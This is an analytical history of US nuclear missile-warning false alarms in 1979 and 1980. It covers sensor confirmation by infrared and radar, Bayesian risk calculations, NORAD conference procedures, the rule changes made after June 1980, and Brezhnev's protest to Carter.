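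The backup could not produce some of the displays that NORAD's staff used to assess an attack in detail. Brown accepted this temporarily because the key displays remained and every post would get the same information.

Computers can also produce different assessments when nothing is broken. Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that the computers at NORAD and the other three posts still processed data differently and could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known this since 1980 and had removed only about half of the differences. An officer at SAC who saw that the two displays did not match would therefore have to consider that both machines might be working as designed.

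## Confirmation by independent sensors

A warning can be passed accurately from a sensor to a general and still be false, because the sensor mistook something harmless for a missile. The main protection against this kind of error was what the US military calls dual phenomenology. Marsh (1985), a US Navy lieutenant who modelled the warning system for a master's thesis, defined it in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* as the use of different types or families of sensors to detect the same launch.

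### Heat and radar

Infrared satellites detect the heat of an ICBM's main motors, which burn for several hundred seconds and take the missile to an altitude of about 200 kilometres, according to Marsh. The smaller motor that then aims the warheads is much harder to detect. Radar instead detects radio waves reflected by a solid object, whether hot or cold, and can track a missile once it rises above the radar's horizon.

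Something that causes a false alarm on one of these sensors usually lacks what the other detects. Sunlight reflected from high clouds can look like a rocket plume, as it did to a Soviet satellite in 1983, but radar cannot track it. A large fire is hot but does not move. A spent rocket stage falling out of orbit can look like a warhead on radar, as one did at Mt. Hebo in October 1979, but its motor is not burning. It heats up only at the end of its fall, when it enters the atmosphere, whereas a missile is hottest on the way up.

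The satellite report also gives a launch point and a direction, so a radar detection confirms it only if the object appears roughly where and when that missile should. But Marsh warned that the system might display two launches if a satellite and a PAVE PAWS radar placed the same launch in different spots, and that debris could make four or five missiles look like 30.

Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and none seems to have involved a natural event that deceived both kinds of sensor. During the Soviet training launch from the Kuril Islands, though, a satellite and a radar could both have correctly detected missiles when no attack was under way. Officers therefore still have to work out where a missile is going after two sensors confirm that it is flying.

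### How much a second alarm adds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why the second sensor matters so much. In its odds form it reads:

```
odds of attack after the alarm =
    odds before  x  chance of the alarm if there is an attack
                    ------------------------------------------
                    chance of the alarm if there is no attack
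```

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of an attack are 1 to 100,000 before any alarm. Each sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one of every 1,000 occasions when officers consult it and no attack is under way. One alarm then multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, which raises them to 990 to 100,000, a probability of about 1%. Even with a sensor this good, nearly all alarms are false because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms.

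If a second, independent sensor also gives an alarm, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 990, to about 9.8 to 1. Two sensors are independent if, when there is no attack, a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely.

A working sensor's silence is also evidence, because the sensor stays silent in 1% of attacks and in 99.9% of trials without an attack. Silence therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by about 0.01.

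| What the sensors report | Odds multiplied by | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, nothing known about the other sensor | 990 | about 1% |
| Two independent alarms | 980,100 | about 91% |
| One alarm, the other sensor working but silent | about 10 | about 0.01% |
| Two alarms, with a possible shared fault | about 9,700 | about 9% |

The last row adds a fault that makes both sensors give a false alarm once in 10,000 trials. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. The shared fault is easy to overlook because it is ten times rarer than either sensor's own false alarms. But those independent false alarms coincide only once in a million trials, so the shared fault is 100 times as common and causes nearly all the false double alarms.

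Eliminating each sensor's own false alarms would hardly help, because the shared fault would still keep the probability of a real attack after two alarms at about 9%. Adding a third sensor with the same fault would hardly help either, but a third alarm from an independent sensor would raise the probability to about 99%.

Requiring both sensors to agree would also raise the share of attacks missed from 1% to about 2%. Marsh made the general point that, with given equipment, a policy that makes a mistaken launch less likely also makes the country more likely to fail to respond to a real attack.

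### What the method requires

Three conditions have to hold before officers can treat two alarms as independent confirmation:

- The sensors respond to different physical causes. Two infrared satellites might mistake the same fire for a launch.
- Their data reach the officers by separate paths, without passing through a computer or link that could corrupt both.
- The event is one that both sensors would have detected by the time officers compare them.

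The separate paths mattered on 9 November 1979 because data from all the sensors came together in NORAD's computers, which could have shown both satellites and radars detecting missiles that did not exist. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the MIT researcher Forden credited the early-warning satellites with a major part in avoiding nuclear war, since their raw data showed no attack then or in June 1980. After June, SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check the direct data before alerting the bombers.

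Automatically merging sensor data can remove this protection. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, reports that China is interested in fusing data from different types of sensor and is optimistic that artificial intelligence can tell real alarms from false ones. It argues that both could undermine dual phenomenology. A fused display may well be more accurate on an ordinary day, but officers who see only the combined result cannot tell whether two sensors agreed or a single program misinterpreted the data from both.

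The condition about what both sensors would detect is easiest to forget when one of them detects nothing. In the first minutes after an ICBM launch, the missile is below the radar's horizon, so the radar would show nothing whether the launch was real or not. An empty radar screen therefore leaves the probability at 1%. The probability falls to 0.01% only if the radar still shows nothing once a real missile should have come into view. A radar that shows nothing because it has broken down also leaves the probability at 1%. A low-flying cruise missile is a harder case because it might not show up clearly on either kind of sensor, and Marsh noted that the United States had no policy for dealing with a cruise missile launch.

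### When the second sensor is too late

Marsh worked out how long confirmation would take. The satellite system reports a probable launch point and direction two minutes after launch, and computers take another half a minute to classify the launch as a threat or not. Radar detects the missile three to seven minutes later, and NORAD's commander needs about half a minute to assess the detection. The table applies these times to missile flights of 30 and 12 minutes.

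| | ICBM | SLBM |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor detects the missile, minutes after launch | 5½ to 9½ | 5½ to 9½ |
| NORAD completes its assessment, minutes after launch | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Minutes left for the president, if firing US missiles takes 3 | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |
| Minutes left for the president, if firing takes 6 | 14 to 18 | 0 |

War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, reports that planners later settled on at least five minutes for the launch sequence, towards the slower end of Marsh's range.

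Waiting for the radar takes only a few of the many minutes available in an ICBM attack, but it may take all the time available in an SLBM attack. A submarine that fired from 500 miles offshore instead of 1,000 would leave no time for a decision, and a missile on a flatter path would stay below the radar's horizon for longer. Marsh's SLBM figures may be slightly pessimistic, since Marsh writes elsewhere in the thesis that PAVE PAWS detects such missiles two to five minutes after launch. Even so, the president would have only a few minutes.

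The president could still wait and retaliate after the first warheads had landed. The time limit applies only to plans that require launching US missiles before then.

### Did launch under attack weaken confirmation?

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD reached a high-confidence assessment. According to Blair, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about whether the Soviet Union was preparing to attack. Positive signs from any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence could already supply one of them, so a false alarm from a single sensor might supply the other.

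In the Bayes example, intelligence would have to multiply the odds of attack by 990, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, to count for as much as a sensor alarm. That is a large increase to infer from signs that an opponent is readying its forces, since an opponent that feared attack would do the same. Such signs also persist, so during a month-long crisis they would be present at every false alarm, and a rule that seemed to require two sources would in practice require only one sensor.

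Blair added that NORAD was worried enough about sabotage and jamming to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. This may have been sensible if sabotage was likely, but it meant that a breakdown could count as a second alarm.

The pressure for speed came from US targeting plans as well as from fear of losing the Minuteman force. The National Security Archive traces it to the early Soviet nuclear programme, when US planners began listing air defences, nuclear command centres, and missile and air bases as "time urgent" targets. They wanted to be able to hit these as soon as warning arrived, so they had a reason to act early even if their own missiles could have survived an attack.

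Marsh's thesis contains the best reply to Blair, although it was not written as one. Marsh distinguished launch under attack, which waits for two families of sensors, from launch on warning, which needs only one. Marsh judged accidental war "not very probable" under the first and significantly more likely under the second. On this view, launch under attack protected confirmation by requiring a second sensor before firing. Marsh also pointed out that one computer system reported attacks while a completely different one controlled missile launches, that trained people judged the data at every step, and that the president made the final decision.

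Marsh and Blair agreed that firing on one sensor's evidence would be dangerous, but differed on whether the requirement for two sensors would survive a crisis. Marsh's own timings support Blair's doubt. If a submarine attack leaves the president between zero and three minutes after confirmation, the pressure to decide before confirmation will be strong. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, found evidence that both superpowers expected a serious crisis to force them into launch on warning. Marsh's reply is convincing for an apparent ICBM attack in calm times, but Blair's worry seems justified for SLBMs in a crisis.

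### Estimates of the risk

Wallace and colleagues also used a mathematical model and NORAD's data on false alarms to estimate the risk under launch on warning. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would have about a 50% chance of occurring during a lengthy crisis.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how such a high figure can arise. Suppose there are 255 alarms a year, the highest annual number of missile display conferences in the NORAD data for 1977 to 1983. A 30-day crisis would then include about 21 alarms. Suppose also that officers take an average of one minute to resolve an alarm, that these times follow an exponential distribution (most are short, a few long), and that the officers must decide within *w* minutes. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*), where e is about 2.718.

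With four minutes available, 1.8% of alarms are still unresolved at the deadline, and the chance of at least one such alarm during the crisis is about 32%. With eight minutes, that chance is 0.7%. These results depend heavily on the one-minute average, which is assumed for this example. If officers took three minutes on average, the chance would be over 99% with four minutes available and over 75% with eight.

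The 50% is not the probability that a crisis ends in nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues point out that an unresolved alarm puts a leader under great pressure to launch but doesn't make a launch certain. They also note that Wallace and colleagues didn't estimate how often crises occur or the risk outside them. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting missile display conferences as false alarms and treating retaliation as automatic once time ran out. The number of conferences had risen partly because the sensors were more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling one. If the 1986 estimate also counted conferences as false alarms, it probably overstates the danger.

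Barrett and colleagues went further and estimated the annual probability that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false warning. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a launch, and ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. Their main assumptions were:

- false alarms are random, and as frequent as in the US data for 1977 to 1983;
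- Russian systems work much like American ones;
- a crisis begins with a probability of between 0 and 6% a year, most likely 2%, and lasts 13 to 30 days;
- both countries require two families of sensors in calm times but only one in a crisis.

The model was run twice, first assuming that leaders might believe a false warning at any time, then assuming that they would believe one only in a crisis.

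| When leaders might believe a false warning | Mean, per year | Median, per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

These figures come from the preprint, which carries a warning that the published article differs significantly. The ranges are more informative than the averages, as Barrett and colleagues also say. The weakest input is the probability that a leader who receives a serious false warning will launch. They knew of only one such case, in 1995, when Russia's president considered how to respond to a Norwegian research rocket and did not launch. Their method starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With one case and no launch, that gives an average of one in three, which reflects the lack of data more than how presidents behave.

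The data on false alarms have problems too. In the model, a threat assessment conference usually means that a second sensor has confirmed the first. But the Mt. Hebo conference followed a report from one radar, and the conferences of November 1979 and June 1980 followed computer faults that no sensor confirmed. The events in the model may therefore have been less dangerous than assumed. On the other hand, the data show either zero or two such conferences in each year, while Odom had already counted three by June 1978, so the true number was probably higher.

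The historical record cannot settle the question because it is consistent with a wide range of annual probabilities. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war would be reason to reject an annual estimate above 8%. At 2% a year, the chance of getting through 37 years without one would be about 47%, and at 0.9%, about 72%. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated the probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50%, or roughly 1% a year. That estimate includes crises that lead directly to nuclear war and conventional wars that escalate, so it is not an estimate for false warnings alone.

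The model is more useful for comparing remedies. In the version where leaders might believe a warning at any time, the median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.5% a year if one country credibly kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, and to 0.3% if both did. False alarms were just as frequent, but officers had longer to resolve them, so this result depends less than the totals do on guesses about how presidents would behave. But governments may not be making such comparisons. A later RAND report found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

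### What newer satellites and radars add

The United States still relies on the same combination of heat sensors and radar. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a missile-warning instruction that US Strategic Command issued in 2011. A newer instruction may have replaced it, but Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, considers the basic design still relevant.

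By 2011 the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) was operating alongside the older Defense Support Program satellites. Under the instruction, an area could get the top rating for regional missile warning only if it had stereo coverage, meaning that two infrared sensors viewed it from different angles. Two views help locate a missile in three dimensions. They also protect against false alarms from reflected sunlight, which is unlikely to reach both satellites at once. Forden thought the Soviet Union had added satellites in a different orbit for this reason. Stereo coverage does not replace radar, however, because both sensors detect heat.

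On the ground, the United States had upgraded radars in Greenland, in England and at Beale in California, and other radars in Alaska and at Cape Cod. PARCS was still in use. A separate satellite system detects nuclear explosions, which provides a third and strong kind of physical evidence, but only after a weapon has gone off.

The instruction still measured warning coverage by the ability to detect ICBM and SLBM launches with both infrared and radar. A system earned a green rating if it covered at least 75% of the threat area, so up to a quarter of that area could be uncovered. A lack of detections would not rule out a launch from the uncovered part, so officers need to know where the gaps are as well as the overall rating.

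The new system also has shared parts. The control station at Buckley in Colorado combines satellite data into reports for both regional commanders and the strategic warning system. A second station runs in parallel, which protects against a fire or a cut cable but not against a software error common to both stations. Regional commanders accept more false reports to get faster warning, because short-range missiles arrive so quickly, while strategic warning is supposed to be unambiguous. Hayes warns that bad data or a cyberattack on the shared equipment could affect both kinds of warning.

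Hayes also doubts that a system built around ballistic missiles can give early warning of newer cruise missiles and drones. Better satellites give the president little extra time after a submarine launch close to the coast. They may report the launch sooner and more accurately, but radar still can't detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon.

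## Warning conferences and the commander's assessment

In the US system, officers at several command posts conferred by telephone to decide what the sensor reports meant, and more senior people joined if a threat persisted. The table shows the three levels of conference around 1980, mainly as Hart and Goldwater described them.

| | Missile display conference | Threat assessment conference | Missile attack conference |
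|---|---|---|---|
| Who convenes it | The NMCC or NORAD | The NMCC, usually once NORAD sees a possible threat | The NMCC |
| Who takes part | Duty officers at NORAD, SAC, the NMCC and its alternate | Also senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and a White House aide | All senior officials, including the president |
| What they decide | Whether the data show a threat to North America | What kind of threat it is, and how to protect forces | Whether and how to retaliate |
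| What it triggers | Nothing automatically, though SAC may alert its bombers on its own authority | Airborne command posts get ready to take off | The president's orders |

A missile display conference ended when NORAD's commander decided whether the data showed a threat. He must have delegated most of these decisions, because there were several conferences a day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes a command director at NORAD who contacts the sensor sites after a launch and tells the other participants whether it threatens North America.

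Hart and Goldwater's figures show how rarely a warning got past the first level.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences dealt with harmless things the sensors had picked up, or with sensor changes that might produce odd readings. Soviet test launches also led to conferences. Brown told Carter there were about 50 to 60 of these a year, and that duty officers quickly dismissed most of them because the missiles were heading elsewhere.

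By the first half of 1980 the duty officers were holding about 12 conferences a day, up from four or five in 1979, so they had plenty of practice with common sensor errors. They had hardly any practice with errors inside NORAD's computers, which were far rarer but caused two of the four threat assessment conferences. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the lowest level worked best on familiar problems.

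These figures leave out the fifth threat assessment conference that GAO lists for 6 June 1980, which the White House and Department of Defense records contradict. GAO also dates the Mt. Hebo alarm to 3 October 1979 on one page and to 15 March 1980 on the next.

### One radar off Oregon

On 3 October 1979, the Mt. Hebo radar, one of three on the west coast, reported a missile and predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The National Military Command Center (NMCC) convened a threat assessment conference and connected Colonel Odom to the call.

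Under the rules, as Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), the NMCC's duty officer should have gone further and convened a "NUCFLASH" conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and General Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. NUCFLASH was a separate type of conference for accidental, unauthorised or unexplained launches and nuclear explosions, and a lone missile heading for the sea fitted that description. The duty officer considered convening one but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

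Odom was pleased that the White House switchboard had worked. He told Brzezinski that it could have connected the president at once, but that the president would have had only uncertain data "on which no confident decision could have been made". This is a good argument for having a middle level, because waking the president sooner doesn't help if nobody can yet tell him whether the missile exists.

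A falling rocket body is a less certain cause of the alarm than Hart and Goldwater and GAO suggest. Two days after the event, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling Soviet object look "less probable", and he thought the cause might never be known. The radar's software was supposed to tell such objects from missiles, so if the later explanation is right, the software failed. That explanation is probably better, since investigators had another year to work on it, but neither later report gives the evidence that changed their minds.

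### Real missiles over the Pacific

The conference of 15 March 1980 (the evening of 14 March in Washington) was about real missiles that Soviet forces had launched from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Early in a missile's flight, a computer can only estimate a range of places where the missile might land, which officers called a threat fan. For one of these missiles, the fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

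The conference began at 9:32 p.m. and lasted five minutes, until the officers established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that he joined the call within a minute. He thought the duty officers might have managed without a conference, but what he heard persuaded him that convening it was prudent.

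Odom mentions two missiles, but Hart and Goldwater count four. Odom may have heard only about the ones that officers were still tracking when he joined, or his note the next day may have been incomplete.

SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m., two minutes before the conference began, without waiting for the officers to work out where the missiles were going.

### What NORAD was confident about

NORAD sent the president and SAC's commander its missile counts and a formal statement of how confident it was in the warning. Ratings of none, medium and high appear in the 1980 records, and there was presumably a low rating too.

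The commander's assessment made judgment a required step. A missile count could reach a screen at SAC without anyone at NORAD having looked at it, as happened in June 1980, but an officer had to give the confidence rating, and other people's next steps depended on it. From at least early 1977, a medium or high assessment during a threat assessment conference was supposed to raise it immediately to a missile attack conference, which a displayed count could not do alone.

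But "confidence" could refer to the equipment or to the threat. On 3 October, Odom heard NORAD repeating "we have high confidence in the system" about a missile that did not exist. A few weeks earlier, the PARCS radar had reported a track with high confidence. Odom noted that the report had been accurate, because PARCS was tracking a real object, which turned out to be falling from orbit. In both cases, high confidence seems to have meant that the equipment was working properly, not that the object was a missile or that the country was under attack.

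The officers in the October conference evidently understood the difference, since nobody convened a missile attack conference, but a person woken at four in the morning might miss it. It would be safer to ask NORAD two questions, whether its equipment was working and whether it believed an attack was under way, and to base the next step on the second answer.

### The changes of June 1980

After 3 June, NORAD, SAC and the NMCC kept open a secure telephone line, called "Voice Tell" in the White House fact sheet of 4 June (now at the National Security Archive). An officer who saw a false warning could tell the other posts to disregard it without first setting up a call.

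The telephone line was useful because it bypassed the computer that was producing the errors. It also depended on someone at the other end knowing more than the screen showed. NORAD's officers could look at the sensor data and say that nothing had been launched. A call would have settled much less if they had been reading an assessment whose origin they could not explain.

The Joint Chiefs also redefined the conferences in their emergency procedures, according to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*. The same paper says that SAC was no longer to raise the readiness of its forces until it had one of two things:

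- a NORAD system confidence of, apparently, medium or high;
- warning data straight from the satellites, or from the PAVE PAWS radars if the satellites were down.

Neither condition would have been met on 3 June, when the satellites and radars showed nothing, so the bomber crews would have stayed indoors. But the Mt. Hebo alarm would have met the first condition, because NORAD had high confidence in the system that night. The second condition lets SAC act without NORAD. This helps if NORAD has been hit or its computers have failed, but a false reading from a single satellite could still lead crews to start their engines.

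The new rules seem to have needed explanation. According to a memorandum sent to Brown on 14 June, the Joint Chiefs' director of operations clarified the interim procedures on 12 June in a message to NORAD, the Atlantic, European and Pacific commands, and the president's airborne command post. A conference call on the same subject followed on 13 June.

A third change addressed the ambiguity about confidence more directly. According to the National Security Archive's summary of a Pentagon fact sheet, NORAD's commander now had to determine that the United States was "under attack" before anyone took more than basic precautionary measures. Working equipment and a real object on the radar would not be enough. The rule would have made no difference on 3 or 6 June, because nobody went beyond precautions on either day. It was meant for situations in which a false warning was more convincing or the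 officers were more nervous.

### Keeping assessment apart from response

By 1980 the Air Force had divided responsibility for missile warning among several commands. SAC managed and maintained the sensors, and another command ran the communications. The command at Cheyenne Mountain kept only its own command post and the job of interpreting the data. Hart and Goldwater found no evidence that this division had contributed to the June incidents, but they thought it was bad management. The officials they spoke to agreed that one commander should be responsible for the whole warning system, and SAC was one of the two obvious candidates.

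That would have given the command with the bombers and missiles the job of deciding whether an attack was under way. The senators asked a number of people whether this was wise, and none favoured combining the two roles. Both jobs would have to be done at a time of "incredible tension and pressure", and they involve different considerations. Hart and Goldwater recommended that one commander manage the equipment, but that assessing an attack stay separate from responding to it. They acknowledged that there had been little or no formal study of the question, called their conclusion "intuitive", and asked the secretary of defense to report on it by March 1981.

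A stronger argument than the one about pressure is that the two commands stood to lose from different mistakes. SAC's commander could lose his bombers by waiting, so he had good reason to act on weak evidence, as SAC did on 14 March, 3 June and 6 June. NORAD's commander had fighters to protect but no bombers or ICBMs, so he was freer to say that a warning was false. If SAC had also judged whether warnings were real, its readiness to act early might have influenced its reading of the data.

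The separation adds a conversation to a process that may have only a few minutes, and it makes a great deal depend on one commander's judgment. The direct lines from the satellites and PAVE PAWS reduced that dependence, since SAC and the NMCC could check NORAD's assessment against some of the same data. The separation was less complete than it looked on paper, because NORAD was judging data from sensors that SAC maintained.

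### Did the checklist prevail on 3 June?

One criticism of the conference system is that on 3 June 1980 officers followed the checklist even though they already knew the data were false. On this view, neither of that month's missile display conferences was necessary, and there was no reasonable explanation for the threat assessment conference. The officers had procedures for a missile attack, but none that let them say they did not trust the display and did not know what was wrong with it.

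The timing supports much of this. According to the Department of Defense account, the duty officers were aware "from the beginning" that the alarm was probably false, because no sensor had detected anything. NORAD assessed the information as false almost as soon as the missile display conference began. The false counts then stopped, but about six minutes later the NMCC's duty officer still moved up to a threat assessment conference.

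Hart and Goldwater write that he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That reasoning has some merit, since not everyone had heard that the warning was false. The NORAD talking paper records that Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles several minutes into that conference. But a threat assessment conference was a poor way to reassure people, because it also set off protective measures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because the conference had been convened, well after NORAD had assessed the warning as false.

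The criticism is less convincing about the missile display conferences. They took little effort, officers held a dozen a day, and they were meant for unexplained counts of incoming missiles. A better complaint is that the one on 3 June came too late. SAC's screen showed missiles from the start, but nobody convened a conference until 14 minutes later, after missiles had appeared on the NMCC's own screen.

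Officers did not always follow procedure. On 3 October the duty officer did not make the NUCFLASH call that the rules technically required. His situation was easier, though, because the predicted impact time passed and that settled the problem. On 3 June the officers had an unexplained fault and no agreed way to close the matter at the lowest level. NORAD formally stated that there was no attack nearly half an hour after the first false count, and only after the NMCC had escalated the conference and asked for the statement.

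On 6 June NORAD gave its formal assessment early, which it had not done in the first incident, and the conference ended almost at once. Everyone had seen the same fault three days before, so the new procedures were not the only reason it ended quickly. Even so, SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

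## Alert measures taken before a warning is confirmed

A precautionary alert measure is a reversible step that protects forces or commanders while officers are still checking a warning. On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command (SAC) sent its bomber crews to their aircraft within two minutes of the first false missiles appearing, well before anyone had convened a conference. SAC could act that early because a crew that starts its engines can switch them off again.

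### What moved on each day

| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | 6 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors | Ten US and Canadian fighters took off from three bases | None took off | None took off |
| Bombers and tankers | No nuclear-armed aircraft activated, according to Brown; some later writers disagree | Crews started engines; no aircraft taxied | Crews started engines; no aircraft taxied |
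| President's airborne command post | Took off without the president | Taxied into position, then stopped | Did not move |
| Pacific Command's airborne command post | No launch reported | Took off and stayed up for several hours | Did not take off |

The fighters that took off during the November 1979 false alarm carried no nuclear weapons and turned back within minutes, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which contains talking points for briefing NATO allies. The telegram attributes their take-off to an alert "prior to that time". This probably means only that the fighters got their orders before officers confirmed that the data were false, because the phrase follows a sentence about officers confirming this within six minutes. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, took the phrase to mean some earlier alert and objected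 that there had been none, as the National Security Archive reports.

No fighters took off during the false warnings of June 1980. The National Security Archive treats this as a sign that "something had been learned" from November 1979, but a simpler explanation is that NORAD, which commanded the fighters, saw a mass raid on its own screens in November and none in June.

The president's airborne command post, a plane kept at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, shows the benefit of acting in small steps. On 3 June its crew automatically began preparing for an emergency launch. By the time the plane had taxied into position, the submarine-launched missiles had disappeared from the NMCC's screen, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold, according to the White House fact sheet at the National Security Archive. SAC's commander also lowered readiness gradually. He had his crews shut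 down their engines but stay in their aircraft, which kept much of the protection with little downside.

Forden and others, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, write that bomber crews also boarded their planes in November. The State Department's telegram supports Brown's denial, but it is weak independent evidence because a senior Pentagon official cleared it before it was sent.

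It is also unclear whether the missile crews were alerted in June. Forden writes that Minuteman crews received preliminary launch warnings, and the *New York Times* reported at the time that they went to a higher state of alert. But Brown's memoranda to Carter mention only aircraft.

### How likely an attack has to be

In the 1950s and 1960s SAC kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that an attack on their bases could not destroy them all. Brown told Carter that better warning had since allowed SAC to keep the bombers on the ground, but SAC therefore had to raise their readiness on any sign of missiles, however unlikely. He pointed out that starting engines now and then was still a much milder measure than flying armed bombers continuously.

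A short calculation shows when it makes sense to act on weak evidence. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way. Let *C* be the cost of moving the bombers if there is no attack, and *L* the extra loss from leaving them where they are if there is one. Then:

```
expected cost of moving  = (1 - p) x C
expected cost of waiting = p x L
```

Moving is better when (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *pL*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *C* < *p*(*C* + *L*), so SAC should move once *p* exceeds a threshold:

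```
p* = C / (C + L)
```

Suppose, for illustration, that starting the engines needlessly does 1 unit of harm, in fuel and lost sleep, and that losing the bombers does a million. The threshold for starting the engines is then a chance of attack of about one in a million. In the earlier two-sensor example, the chance was 1% after one alarm, and about 0.01% if the other sensor was working but gave no alarm. Even the lower figure is 100 times the threshold. The Department of Defense told Carter on 7 June that SAC started engines on data it knew to be ambiguous. That practice made sense if a needless start really did so little harm.

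The same formula sets a much higher threshold for firing a missile than for starting an engine, so one false display can justify starting an engine but fall far short of justifying a launch. A needless launch would start a nuclear war, so *C* is likely to be larger than *L*. If *C* is ten times *L*, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. That is roughly the probability in the example after two independent alarms, so even full confirmation would barely justify a launch.

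### What a crisis does to the threshold

In a political crisis, an attack is more likely even before an alarm sounds, so the same alarm is more likely to be real. But a needless alert is also more dangerous, because the adversary may mistake it for preparation to strike and respond by preparing its own forces or striking first.

Suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack, before any alarm, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a needless alert has a 1 in 10,000 chance of provoking a war that does 100 million units of harm. The expected harm from provoking a war is then 10,000 units, so *C* rises from 1 to 10,001 and the threshold rises from one in a million to about 1%.

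| | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for moving | about 0.0001% | about 1% |
| Probability after one alarm, nothing known about the other sensor | about 1% | about 50% |
| Probability after one alarm, the other sensor working but silent | about 0.01% | about 1% |

In calm times, the engines should start in both cases. In the crisis, the arguments for and against starting them in the second case are nearly balanced, although the officers see exactly the same thing on their screens as in calm times. A single alarm now indicates an even chance of war, so a duty officer would find it very hard to wait for the second sensor, even though checking is much more valuable in a crisis.

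A standing order to start engines on any alarm doesn't account for this. A person writing such an order in peacetime is likely to think of *C* as fuel and inconvenience.

### The new rule on moving forces

Until June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of attack. Under the new rule in *3/6 June False Indications*, he had to wait for NORAD to report medium or high confidence, or for direct sensor data.

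The Joint Chiefs sent wider instructions on 12 and 27 June, telling commands not to raise their readiness or move forces in response to generated threat data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. That rule would have kept the Pacific Command's plane on the ground on 3 June, when no sensor had reported a missile.

Under the rule for SAC, NORAD's confidence could be enough by itself, whereas the Joint Chiefs' messages seem to have required sensor data in every case. The rules may differ because they applied to different commands. SAC is not listed as a recipient of the 12 June message, although it took part in the conference call the next day.

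The exact wording would settle this, but it is still secret. The US government declassified part of the memorandum that Brown received on 14 June 1980 only in January 2025. The passage on the conference call reads "It was made clear that:", and the government has withheld what follows. A code beside the gap marks the missing text as information about current emergency plans or vulnerabilities, so officials apparently thought that 45-year-old procedures could still reveal something about present ones.

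On 13 June, a day after the Joint Chiefs' first message, Brown wrote to Carter that SAC must raise its readiness on any warning indication, which does not fit the new rule. He was suggesting answers to questions about the false alerts, so he may have been describing the procedure in force when the alerts happened.

There are two good reasons for the change to checking the direct data before starting engines, although the threshold formula seems to favour starting them immediately if doing so does almost no harm. First, SAC's display of the data sent by NORAD had shown false missiles three times in ten days, so a missile count on it was much weaker evidence than an alarm from a good sensor. Second, needless alerts were evidently doing more harm by then than wasting fuel. Brown had written on 7 June that the United States must avoid repeating incidents that weakened its own confidence in the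 system or the Soviet view of it. The check would also take little time, because SAC had the direct data on a second display.

But the rule made SAC more dependent on a few sensors. The older radars in Florida, which watched the Gulf of Mexico, reported only to NORAD. If they detected a submarine launch that the satellites had missed, SAC would have to wait for NORAD to state its confidence, with the missiles a few minutes away.

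### Brezhnev's protest

Within days of the November alert, Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a complaint from Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to Carter. Some documents date the visit to 14 November, but Vance wrote in his report to Carter, dated the 13th and held at the National Security Archive, that Dobrynin came "today".

Brezhnev wrote that the news must cause "extreme anxiety" in any national leader. He was especially troubled by reports that neither Carter nor Brown had heard about the warning, because the world could then be "on the brink of a precipice" without the president knowing. He wrote that there should be no errors in such matters, "not 99 but all 100 per cent", and added that people had taken the decisions, even if a computer had made the mistake.

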